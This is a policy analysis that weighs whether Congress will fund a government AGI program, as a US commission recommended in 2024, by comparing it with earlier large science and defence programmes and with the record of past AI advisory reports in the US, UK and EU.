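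The government has also become more eager to buy AI models. Basumallik and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". This plan to buy from competing companies suggests that the government is not preparing to merge them.

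None of this counts as partial adoption. Officials who can hold back a release influence when the public gets a model, but they don't pay for the research or decide what the company builds next. The events do show how fast the executive branch can act on AI without a new law. It took a company's best models off the market for 19 days, while Congress has not authorized an AGI program in two years. Officials can also respond to some of the worries behind the 2024 recommendation with smaller measures. For example, the 2026 NDAA tells the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Guidance is a weak defense against a determined spy agency, but if officials believe it works, they lose one of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main reasons for moving the research into a government facility.

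The September order makes it harder to identify an AGI organization by its name. It directed agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). An office with those words in its title might only buy chatbots for a department. To decide whether it is a Government AGI project, a forecaster would have to read its mission and budget.

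### What the commissioners asked for next

The commissioners seem to have turned to other priorities, at least in public. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and none of the public ones repeats the 2024 recommendation for a program to build AGI. That year the commission proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. Congress would fund work on quantum computers that could outperform ordinary ones in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science, along with new laboratories, training programs and an institute for quantum software.

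The argument for the quantum technology proposal closely follows the one for AGI. The commissioners warn that moving first could have "irreversible strategic consequences", and they presume that China is racing and probably hiding its most advanced work. But the quantum proposal is easier to act on because it has a deadline, three fields in which to judge success and an institution that a legislator could write into a bill. Like the AGI recommendation, it has no dollar amount.

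Another 2025 item asks for a government-owned, contractor-run factory that would mass-produce drones and favor designs ready within 12 to 24 months. The commissioners can evidently describe a new public organization in some detail when they want one. They did not propose a government-owned, contractor-run laboratory for AGI, although that would be an obvious form for such a project.

The AI recommendations in the 2025 list mostly aim to limit China's access. The commissioners wanted advanced chips to carry tracking technology, and they wanted Chinese customers to rent certain chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The American effort they asked for was in robots and other autonomous machines, coordinated by a task force under the national security adviser.

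The commissioners often repeat recommendations. According to the 2025 list, they had recommended changes to the screening of foreign investment in 2017 and 2023 before doing so again. So the absence of the AGI request from that list is some evidence that the program had become less of a priority. It does not show that they changed their minds, since a commission with one list a year may prefer to use it for new ideas.

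The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from chips to finished models. The proposals that Radio Free Asia describes are again defensive. One would require independent security checks and time-limited permission before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (which users can download and run themselves) in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. A proposed "U.S. Data Initiative" would coordinate how federal agencies manage data. A related rule would stop data brokers from passing sensitive personal data to people under Chinese jurisdiction, even if the person concerned consents.

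A third proposal keeps a small part of the 2024 recommendation. It would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including capacity for the most advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory. The DX rating would have given similar protection to the government's own orders. This proposal would protect American buyers in general, most of them private companies, whether or not there is a national project to supply.

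The press summary of the 2026 list does not include a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. This is fair evidence that the commissioners did not make one, because it would have been the most newsworthy AI proposal on the list. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea in 2024, had become the commission's vice chair by then, so a loss of influence is unlikely to explain why the call was not renewed.

The classified recommendation of 2025 leaves some doubt, because if it is about AGI, neither the request nor Congress's response would appear in the public record.

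## Large science and defense programs that followed advice, and some that did not

The USCC modeled its proposed "Manhattan Project-like" program on one famous crash program, but a single case makes a poor base rate. A fairer reference class includes any proposal for a large new technical program that would need its own public money, whether or not the government went on to build it. That class covers the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but also a particle accelerator that Congress canceled with the tunnel partly dug and a plan to send people to Mars that Congress never funded.

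### The Manhattan Project

For two years the atomic bomb was a minor research topic. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that a powerful uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany seemed to be working on it. In October Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee received its first money, $6,000, in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Gosling's history for the Energy Department. University laboratories did the early research, mostly with money from private foundations.

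Expert advice did not help the atomic bomb program at first. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium research. In May the reviewers told him that a bomb was possible, but certainly not before 1945. They were right about the date, but Bush wanted evidence that uranium would matter in a war he expected the United States to join soon. A second review in July offered no promise of immediate applications either.

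British findings persuaded him. That July, scientists on the code-named MAUD Committee estimated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion. They thought existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Briggs put the committee's final reports in a safe and showed them to nobody, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. But Bush had already received a draft through his organization's London office. On 9 October he took the findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible on research and to come back before starting production.

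The MAUD report gave Bush an estimate of the material needed for a bomb, a method of producing it and a date. The USCC's recommendation has none of these, so it is closer to Einstein's letter than to the MAUD report.

The date of the decision to build the atomic bomb depends on which approval counts. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, Roosevelt approved production on 19 January 1942, when he returned Bush's latest report with a note telling him to keep it in his own safe. The department's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes the same note as a tentative go-ahead. Roosevelt told the Army to take over construction in June 1942, General Leslie Groves took command in September, and Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December. The research order came three months after the MAUD report, the note six months after it, and the final approval 17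 months after it. The final approval came 40 months after Einstein's letter. Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project. Forecasters could have the same difficulty dating the start of a government AGI project.

Roosevelt ordered the research two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so a credible technical report was enough for that step. The expensive steps came after the attack. The war also spared the project most of the obstacles of a peacetime program. Within two days of taking command, Groves had secured a higher priority rating for materials, much like the DX rating that the USCC wants for AI. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check without knowing what it was for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original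 estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Few members of Congress had been able to object.

### Apollo

President Kennedy's advisers did not recommend a crash program to reach the Moon. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960), written by six experts for President Eisenhower, estimated that a landing was possible in about 1975, for $26 billion to $38 billion on top of the cost of earlier missions. The panel could not justify putting people in space on purely scientific grounds. Eisenhower reportedly answered that he would not "hock his jewels" for a Moon landing. Three weeks later, the Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961), from Kennedy's transition team, urged him to stop advertising the existing human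 spaceflight program as the country's main goal in space, and to be ready to cancel it if it proved unsound.

There was no obvious support for an emergency space effort before the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, according to CBS News. The failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a few days later added to the pressure on President Kennedy, who ordered a review of the space program on 20 April. Eight days later, Vice President Lyndon Johnson replied in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961) that a Moon landing in 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, James Webb, the head of NASA, suggested promising a landing by the end of the decade instead, to leave time for problems. On 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Congress for $531 million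 for the first year and estimated a further $7 billion to $9 billion over five years (speech reprinted in NASA, *The Decision to Go to the Moon*).

Kennedy could move so quickly because NASA planners had been aiming for a Moon landing since 1959, and concept studies had followed in 1960. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* credits those studies with allowing the agency to answer him at once. The 43 days therefore measure how long he took to choose an existing plan. If a shock made a president want an AGI project tomorrow, officials would first have to work out what the project would be. The Pentagon's AGI committee could shorten that delay if it does its work.

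The Planetary Society puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service uses a lower NASA figure of $19.4 billion and finds that spending peaked at 0.4 percent of national output, the same share as the Manhattan Project. Apollo averaged about $1.4 billion a year over 14 years, compared with $3 billion in 1966, the peak year, but comparisons with AI often treat the peak as the yearly cost. An AGI program on the same scale would cost around $100 billion in its biggest year and perhaps half that in an average one.

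The United States is paying for another Moon program, Artemis, without a shock like Gagarin's flight. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that by their first landings, Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and Artemis will have cost roughly $105 billion. Part of the difference must come from technology Apollo had to invent. Dreier also thinks the government funded Apollo as a race it had to win and never treated Artemis that way.

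Apollo is therefore weak evidence that governments follow commissions, and better evidence for Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a rival's success can push a president to start a huge program that his experts had advised against.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is the clearest case of expert advice leading to a large civilian program, though much happened before the advice arrived. Biologists began discussing the idea in 1985, and many disliked it. At a meeting in June 1986, Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate, estimated that the sequence would cost about $3 billion. The audience applauded a colleague who warned that researchers could end up indentured to a mindless task.

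The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a panel on the human genome project and deliberately included sceptics. *The Human Genome Project* (Cook-Deegan, 1991) describes how Gilbert, the project's most forceful advocate, resigned from the panel because he planned to sequence the genome through a private company. His departure made agreement easier, since some members had been reacting against him. The sceptics reshaped the project to begin with maps and better technology, and then supported it.

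The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (February 1988) recommended that additional funding rise rapidly to $200 million a year, with none of it taken from other biomedical research. Most panel members wanted a single agency to lead. The Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* reported that the sum would add only 3 percent to federal spending on biological research. According to Time's *The Gene Hunt*, the panel's endorsement was what turned the tide.

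Cook-Deegan's account makes the panel look less decisive, because both the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department already had budget lines for genome research in fiscal year 1988, which began four months before the panel reported. He thinks a hostile or lukewarm report would probably have stopped the project for several years, but a favorable one could not guarantee its success.

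Congress did not follow the advice closely. The Department of Energy's *Budget* lists $27.9 million for 1988 and $86.7 million for 1990, the year the project formally began. The administration had requested $128 million for 1990, which Congress was expected to accept, according to The Scientist's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership*. Spending did not pass $200 million until 1995, and after adjusting for inflation, it took two or three more years to reach the level the panel had requested. The two agencies also continued to sponsor the work together, according to the Department of Energy's *History*, although a majority of the panel had wanted one leader. An earlier advisory committee had told the Department of Energy to begin with $40 million in 1989 and reach $200 million within five years. The department got $18.5 million in 1989 and never much more than $90 million in a year.

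The project still finished in 2003. Its peak budget of $437 million was about 0.004 percent of national output, a hundredth of Apollo's peak share. In dollars, that is closer to one round of Genesis Mission awards than to the program the USCC had in mind.

### The National Quantum Initiative

Congress can move faster when a program needs little money and nobody has to give anything up. In mid-2017 a group of physicists and companies proposed a national program in quantum technology, partly because China and Europe were spending heavily on it. Sponsors introduced the National Quantum Initiative Act in June 2018, and President Trump signed it that December. It authorized about $1.2 billion over five years, roughly 0.001 percent of national output a year. Most of the money was for research at existing agencies, and the act created a small office to coordinate them.

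This is the closest example of what an agenda commission can expect to get. No disaster prompted it, and the argument about foreign competition resembled the USCC's argument about AGI. But Congress spread the work across several agencies and many universities and set no single goal comparable to building a bomb or landing on the Moon.

### Two plans for Mars

In 1984 Congress provided for a National Commission on Space to set long-term goals. Its chairman, Thomas Paine, had run NASA during the first Moon landing. In May 1986 the commission proposed returning to the Moon by 2005 and sending people to Mars by 2015, but neither happened.

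The Mars panel's advice came at a terrible time. The space shuttle *Challenger* had broken apart in January, killing seven astronauts, and a crisis commission under former secretary of state William Rogers reported on the accident in June. NASA redesigned the faulty booster joint as the Rogers commission recommended, and the shuttle flew again in 1988. Two panels had advised NASA within weeks of each other, and the government acted on the one that dealt with the disaster. That fits Jordan Tama's theory, although fixing a booster is far cheaper than going to Mars.

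On 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush took up Paine's ideas and called for a permanent return to the Moon and then a journey to Mars. The plan became the Space Exploration Initiative. NASA's internal study that autumn implied a cost of around $500 billion over two or three decades, an average of 0.3 to 0.4 percent of 1989 national output each year, which is about Apollo's share at its peak. Congress gave the initiative almost nothing, and it faded within a few years.

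This may be the most discouraging case for the AGI forecast. A commission supported the proposal, a president publicly adopted it, and an agency was eager to carry it out. But there was no rival to compete with, since the Soviet Union was no longer racing to Mars.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

A program can also fail after Congress has funded it, as one particle accelerator did. In 1983 a panel of physicists advised the Energy Department to build the world's most powerful accelerator, a ring 54 miles around. President Reagan approved the project in January 1987. The department chose a site in Texas the following year, and construction began.

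The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and foreign governments contributed much less than planners had hoped. Support in Congress had also been broader when many states still hoped to win the site. After Texas won it, legislators from other states were being asked to fund a project there while trying to cut the deficit. Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion. Even its largest yearly budget, roughly half a billion dollars, was less than 0.01 percent of national output.

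A forecaster judging the outcome in 1990 would have counted the collider as a success for its advisers, because it had passed every step except the last.

### Manhattan Projects for energy

After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, Congress created a new energy research agency within a year and a full energy department in 1977. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". Spending on energy technology peaked in 1980 at 0.1 percent of national output, a quarter of the peak for the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Oil prices then fell, and most of the funding fell with them. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to back projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986.

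Over 35 years, the U.S. government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology, more than it spent on Apollo. The Congressional Research Service traces the weaker reputation of these energy programs partly to their goals. Officials wanted energy that was secure, cheap and clean, and sometimes had to choose among those goals. Private companies and households also had to want the result, whereas the government itself was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket.

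People still called for a new Manhattan Project. In January 2009 a member of the House introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, with seven targets ranging from affordable alternative vehicles to nuclear fusion. It would also have set up another commission to advise Congress. In June the House voted 256 to 172 against adding it to a larger energy bill.

### The cases together

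The table shows the time from the advice, or from the event that prompted the program, to formal approval. The choice of starting date is partly a matter of judgment. The shares of national output for the atomic bomb, Apollo and energy research come from the Congressional Research Service, and the others are approximate.

| Program | Advice or trigger | Approval | Lag | Peak share of national output | Result |
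|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | MAUD report, July 1941 | December 1942 | 17 months | 0.4% | Bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | Gagarin's flight, April 1961 | May 1961 | 1 month | 0.4% | Landing in 1969 |
| Human Genome Project | Research Council report, February 1988 | October 1990 | 32 months | 0.004% | Finished in 2003 |
| National Quantum Initiative | Scientists' proposal, mid-2017 | December 2018 | 18 months | 0.001%, as authorized | Program set up |
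| Energy research | Oil embargo, October 1973 | October 1974 | 12 months | 0.1% | Shrank in the 1980s |
| Super Collider | Physicists' panel, 1983 | January 1987 | 42 months | Under 0.01% | Congress cancelled it in 1993 |
| National Commission on Space | Report, May 1986 | None | None | None | No program |
| Space Exploration Initiative | President's speech, July 1989 | None from Congress | None | Near zero; plan implied 0.3–0.4% | Faded away |
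| New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence | Bill, January 2009 | None | None | None | House rejected it |

### Why famous successes mislead

The government approved six of the nine programs in the table, and four of the nine reached their goal or became lasting programs. Someone who knew only the first four rows would conclude that governments always build what they seriously consider, usually within a year and a half. That would be survivorship bias, which means judging a group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed.

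Even those shares are too high, because the table includes only the failures people remember. Members of Congress, scientists and columnists have called for Manhattan Projects on cybersecurity, Alzheimer's disease and much else, and nobody keeps a list. If 20 forgotten proposals of similar ambition were never approved, the share approved would fall from six in nine to six in 29, or 21 percent. The 20 is invented, but the true number is certainly above zero.

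Official lists have a milder form of the same problem. AIP's *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) summarizes a review of 30 large research projects, with the first and latest cost estimates for each. The projects were not chosen for their fame, so they are a better sample than a list of successes. But a proposal needs an estimated cost and completion date to appear on such a list, and most proposals never get that far.

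The Manhattan Project was also unusual among wartime science programs. Gross and Sampat (2022) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Bush ran. They note that people who want to copy the wartime model often invoke the bomb, although the agency also began and managed dozens of other programs. Those are a better guide to what wartime science programs were usually like.

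Looking only at programs that survived also makes the lag look shorter. The median wait for approval is about 18 months for the first four programs, but 32 months for all nine if the three that never won approval count as the longest waits. By December 2026 the USCC's recommendation had waited a little over 24 months. Five of the nine programs had no formal approval after that long, and two of those five, the genome project and the collider, got it later. That sample is too small to give a probability, but it suggests that a two-year wait makes approval less likely without ruling it out.

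Program size separates these cases better than the quality of the advice does. Every program that reached 0.1 percent of national output followed a war, a Soviet success or an oil embargo. The three approved without such a shock, on the genome, quantum technology and the collider, each stayed below 0.01 percent, which would be about $3 billion a year today. Judging by these cases, Congress might plausibly give an AGI program that much without a shock, while $100 billion would need one like Gagarin's flight.

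### What industry was already doing

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research by threat, goal, customer and cost. An AGI project would fall between the first two and energy research. Its supporters see a foreign rival, and the military would be one customer, but businesses and the public would be customers too, as they are for energy. No test of its success would be as clear as a nuclear explosion or a Moon landing.

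The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project and Apollo is that private companies are already trying to build AGI. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1941 or to put people on the Moon in 1961. When Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant, its managers resisted and told him they thought plutonium was unlikely to be mass-produced by 1945. He appealed to their patriotism. Without the government, neither the bomb nor the Moon landing would have happened nearly as soon. Nobody can say that about AGI, since American companies are already spending several times Apollo's peak share of national output on AI infrastructure.

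The government did face an existing industry in another part of the space program. The Wiesner committee found that companies already had communications satellite projects under way without government support. Because the investment was beyond even the largest private companies, the committee recommended that the government provide facilities and extra money, and it did not suggest taking the projects over. That is a reasonable precedent for how officials treat a technology that industry wants to sell, but in AI the investment is not beyond the largest private companies.

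The genome project is the best evidence that a public program can survive private competition. Gilbert's company never got going, but in 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started another, Celera, and promised to finish first. The government neither bought Celera nor tried to stop it. The public project sped up, and its budget rose from $303.8 million in 1998 to $360.6 million in 2000. Its scientists kept publishing their data for free, and they could justify the expense because a company had reason to charge for the sequence. An AGI project would need a similar justification, such as tighter security or public control. It would also start behind private companies, whereas the public genome project was eight years old when Celera appeared.

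The Manhattan Project also relied on private companies, as supporters of the USCC's plan can fairly point out, and that plan would work through contracts. But DuPont had no rival product to give up when Groves used its engineers. An AI company joining a state project would have to commit researchers and chips that now earn money from its own customers. It would probably want a high price for them, or a share in what the project built.

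## What earlier advisory reports on AI and computing led to

In March 2021, more than three years before the USCC asked for an AGI program, another congressional commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), told Congress to spend far more on AI so that the United States would stay ahead of China. Both commissions advised Congress on AI and competition with China, and enough time has passed to see what Congress did with the NSCAI's advice. Advisers in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations have since produced their own reports. None of these reports, including the NSCAI's, asked for a state project to build AGI. The NSCAI came nearest in its *Blueprint for Action*, a volume of detailed proposals that lists "Toward more general AI" last among 11 research priorities.

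### A commission that drafted its own bills

Congress set up the NSCAI in 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It was an agenda commission with a broad mandate from Congress, so going by Tama's adoption rates, about a third of its main proposals would be expected to succeed. It prepared better than most commissions. According to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), its 756-page final report came with draft executive orders for the White House and bills that lawmakers could copy.

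By its own count, the NSCAI got 19 recommendations into the defense act for 2021. Congress finished work on that act on 1 January 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021). That was two months before the commission's final report, so these recommendations must have come from its interim reports.

The figure of 19 is hard to turn into a rate, because the interim reports contained many more proposals. Several of the successes were also small. One was for the Pentagon to use an existing exchange program to bring in AI specialists from technology companies, and another was for the head of its Joint AI Center to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. A former NSCAI spokesperson also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*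 (2021). Government auditors found that the bureau had not explained how it would avoid interfering with another agency with a similar mission.

In the House Armed Services Committee's version of the following year's defense bill, committee members Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik secured nearly a dozen amendments that came directly from the NSCAI (Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*). House and Senate negotiators may have dropped some of them. Stefanik had sponsored the 2018 bill behind the commission, so it had a supporter in Congress before it began work.

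The final act did include Section 247, which required the Pentagon to report to Congress on what it was doing about the NSCAI's recommendations to it and how much money each activity had, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. Most advice lapses without anyone having to explain why, but this provision made the Pentagon account for its response. Representative Harrigan's amendment on a Pentagon-led AGI project would have a similar effect if it becomes law.

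Some critics thought the commission was influential for the wrong reasons. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that it was "extraordinarily conflicted", since several members' companies sold the kind of services it wanted the government to buy. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, replied that most members came from outside the industry. Either way, a proposal that brings business to large companies has lobbyists to support it after the commission closes, and the USCC's AGI program would have them too.

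Four days after the NSCAI closed in October 2021, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, the policy group that Michael Kuiken now advises. Bajraktari became its chief executive.

The House's Future of Defense Task Force, which reported in 2020, also held up the Manhattan Project as a model for winning the AI race. Rep. Seth Moulton's office (2023) later judged that the government had fully or nearly carried out 14 of the task force's 55 recommendations, partly carried out or started 34, and made little progress on seven. The success rate is therefore 25 percent if only the first group counts, or 87 percent if the second group counts too. Moulton had helped lead the task force, so his office had little reason to be strict.

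### Chip subsidies

The largest sum Congress spent on any NSCAI recommendation went to semiconductor factories. The idea came from outside the commission. Sponsors introduced a chip subsidy bill in June 2020, and Congress included its main provisions, but no funding, in the defense act for 2021. The NSCAI's final report then urged Congress to fund them and add a 40 percent tax credit. In August 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in factory subsidies and a 25 percent credit.

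By then a chip shortage had stopped production at car plants, and the chip companies had lobbied hard. The NSCAI probably made the bill somewhat easier to support, which Tama describes as the usual effect of a respected panel, but we can't know that the subsidies would have failed without the commission.

The law provided nearly $53 billion in direct funding for chips, most of it over five years. That is about 0.04 percent of national output a year, while the genome project, the collider and the National Quantum Initiative each stayed below about 0.01 percent. The chip shortage was a kind of shock, though much milder than an oil embargo or a Soviet cosmonaut's flight.

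The same law appropriated several years of money for factories but only authorized larger research budgets, leaving later Congresses to fund them. Appropriations for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Energy Department and the federal standards agency then fell well short of the authorized levels, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. SCSP (2024) also called the act underfunded.

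The NSCAI also proposed a National Technology Foundation, an independent agency that would move inventions from the laboratory to the market, with a budget of about $20 billion a year by 2026. In the 2022 law, Congress instead authorized a technology directorate within the NSF, with $20 billion over five years. The directorate had the same purpose but lacked the proposed independence and about four-fifths of the yearly budget. Congress then appropriated less than it had authorized.

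### The $32 billion target

The NSCAI's largest request for AI itself was for non-defense research. The government had spent about $1 billion on it in 2020, and the commission wanted Congress to double the amount every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares that target with about $3.3 billion in 2025. That figure is a little generous, since the $3.316 billion listed by NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, is what the president requested for 2025 and includes some Pentagon offices.

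NITRD (2026) gives later figures for each agency. The table below shows "core" AI research, meaning programs whose main subject is AI, with and without the Pentagon's share.

| Fiscal year | Path to the target | Core AI research, all agencies | Without the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.24 billion | $1.56 billion |
| 2025 (estimate) | $16 billion | $2.36 billion | $1.60 billion |
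| 2026 (request) | $32 billion | $1.83 billion | $1.25 billion |

Including AI work inside other computing programs raises the 2026 request to $2.8 billion, still under 9 percent of the commission's target. Congress may have provided more than the president requested, since it funded all five agencies in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* above his 2026 request. But it would have had to provide more than ten times the request to reach the target.

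The target failed despite having prominent supporters. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group published a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which urged the government to reach the NSCAI's $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". The group's four members included Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds, who later sponsored the Pentagon's AGI committee. The roadmap set no date and applied the figure to "AI innovation", a looser category than research.

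Their roadmap was a statement of intent, and the appropriators did not follow it. For 2025, Congress held research funding at the previous year's level through a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends existing budgets. Large requests usually fail this way, without a vote against them, and no spending bill came close to the $32 billion.

Public funding may also have come to seem less necessary. CSIS puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, and by 2026 companies were spending several times that on infrastructure alone. CSIS concedes that the NSCAI's target may no longer be feasible, but argues that public research still matters because it includes early work that companies neglect, such as AI interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs). That argument would be harder to make for an AGI program, because companies already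 pay to build the most capable systems.

A forecaster should give this case more weight than the 19 successes. The NSCAI had draft legislation, loyal sponsors and a Senate majority leader who endorsed its spending target. Even so, non-defense spending in 2025 reached at most about a fifth of the planned level. The USCC had none of those advantages in 2024, and a program on the scale of Apollo would cost three times as much as the NSCAI's target.

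### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), one of the NSCAI's cheaper proposals, has gone through almost every step from report to program. It gives university researchers access to computers, data and software that only large companies can normally afford. Academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford already wanted a national research cloud before the NSCAI reported.

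The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence first asked for a task force to plan a national AI research resource, and Congress created the task force in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. In its final report, the commission asked for $30 million a year to carry out the plan, with additional contributions from companies. It wanted to rely on commercial cloud services to avoid the "high startup costs of a government-run data center".

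The task force published its plan in January 2023 and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, or 14 times the commission's figure. The estimate grew once experts had to say what a useful system would contain, and the estimate for an AGI program that starts without a budget could grow for the same reason.

Congress did not fund the plan. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 with computing power and software from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (Government Executive, 2026). The order needed no new law because the NSF already had the authority to support research and the companies were willing to donate. The companies had good reason to donate, since students who learn on their tools may become customers.

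The CREATE AI Act, which would give the program its own legal basis, has moved more slowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025 after an earlier version failed to pass (Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025)). President Trump's AI Action Plan supported the NAIRR that summer, but in September the bill still had not passed despite support from both parties (Tech Brew, 2025). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that approval as the latest action, with no vote by the full House. A Senate version also exists.

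The NSF went ahead anyway, and on 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR operations center with $35 million over five years (Bruch (2026)). The operations center will run the program's website, coordinate the organizations that supply computing power, and train users. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to the NSF, compared with about 400 research teams a year earlier.

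The award comes to $7 million a year, less than 2 percent of the yearly budget the task force recommended. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the award pays for coordination while companies and other NSF programs supply the computers. Even so, as of late 2026 the NAIRR has a permanent office but no law establishing it and no dedicated budget on the scale its planners thought it needed.

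The NSF, its host, is also under pressure. The president's 2026 budget would have cut the agency's spending on computing research from $1.96 billion to $0.84 billion. Congress gave the NSF more than he asked for, but Scientific American reported that legislators at a 2026 hearing were still asking about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants.

The NAIRR survived a change of president even though Congress did not pass its bill. That is somewhat encouraging for a commission that wants a program to exist, but not for one that wants a program of a certain size. The Genesis Mission also relies on existing authority and donated computing credits, so it could follow the same path.

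### Britain's supercomputer and its 50-point plan

British governments have more control over legislation and spending than American presidents do, so they can adopt expensive advice faster. In March 2023 an independent review of Britain's computing needs recommended an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Within days the Conservative government promised about £900 million for that machine and a separate set of AI computers. In October it announced that the University of Edinburgh would host the supercomputer.

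A new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of technology pledges on 2 August 2024, including the University of Edinburgh's exascale supercomputer. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it, and its vice chancellor began lobbying politicians to restore the money (Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*). Ministers argued that their predecessors had never properly allocated the funds. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh (Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025)). Builders started work on the site a year later, and it should be finished in autumn 2027 (EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026)).

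The 2023 review would have counted as a success in October 2023 and a failure a year later. By late 2026 it looks like a success again, at a cost of about $1 billion.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 shows how much a government can do with advice it wanted. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan at the request of UK ministers, who committed to act on all 50 of his recommendations (OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026)). A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report claimed that the government had met its commitments on 38 of them, or 76 percent.

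That is the highest success rate among these cases, but the government was judging itself. A commitment can also be modest, such as publishing a strategy, and meeting it doesn't mean the strategy has worked. Progress also varied by subject. *AI report card update* (2026), from the London law firm Lewis Silkin, counted only half of the recommendations on regulation as met, with officials still working on "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI products under supervision.

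The plan's most expensive goal is to expand computing power. The government reported that the country's AI computing capacity grew tenfold between 2024 and 2025, from 2 to 21 exaflops (a measure of computing speed). That is 5 percent of the 2030 goal of 420 exaflops, and Britain would have to almost double its capacity every year to reach it (21 × 1.82⁵ ≈ 420). Ministers could truthfully mark an action as delivered while most of the spending was still to come.

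### The Draghi report and its scorekeepers

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on competitiveness that covered AI and computing along with energy, defense and medicines. He estimated that Europe needed €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. Several organizations have tracked what came of the report.

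| Count | Date | Fully implemented | Partly implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Policy Innovation Council | September 2025 | 11% | 20% |
| Figures from CaixaBank Research | January 2026 | 15% | 24% |
| Institut Montaigne | May 2026 | 30% (its overall rate) | – |
| Joint European Disruptive Initiative | September 2026 | 26% (its overall rate) | – |

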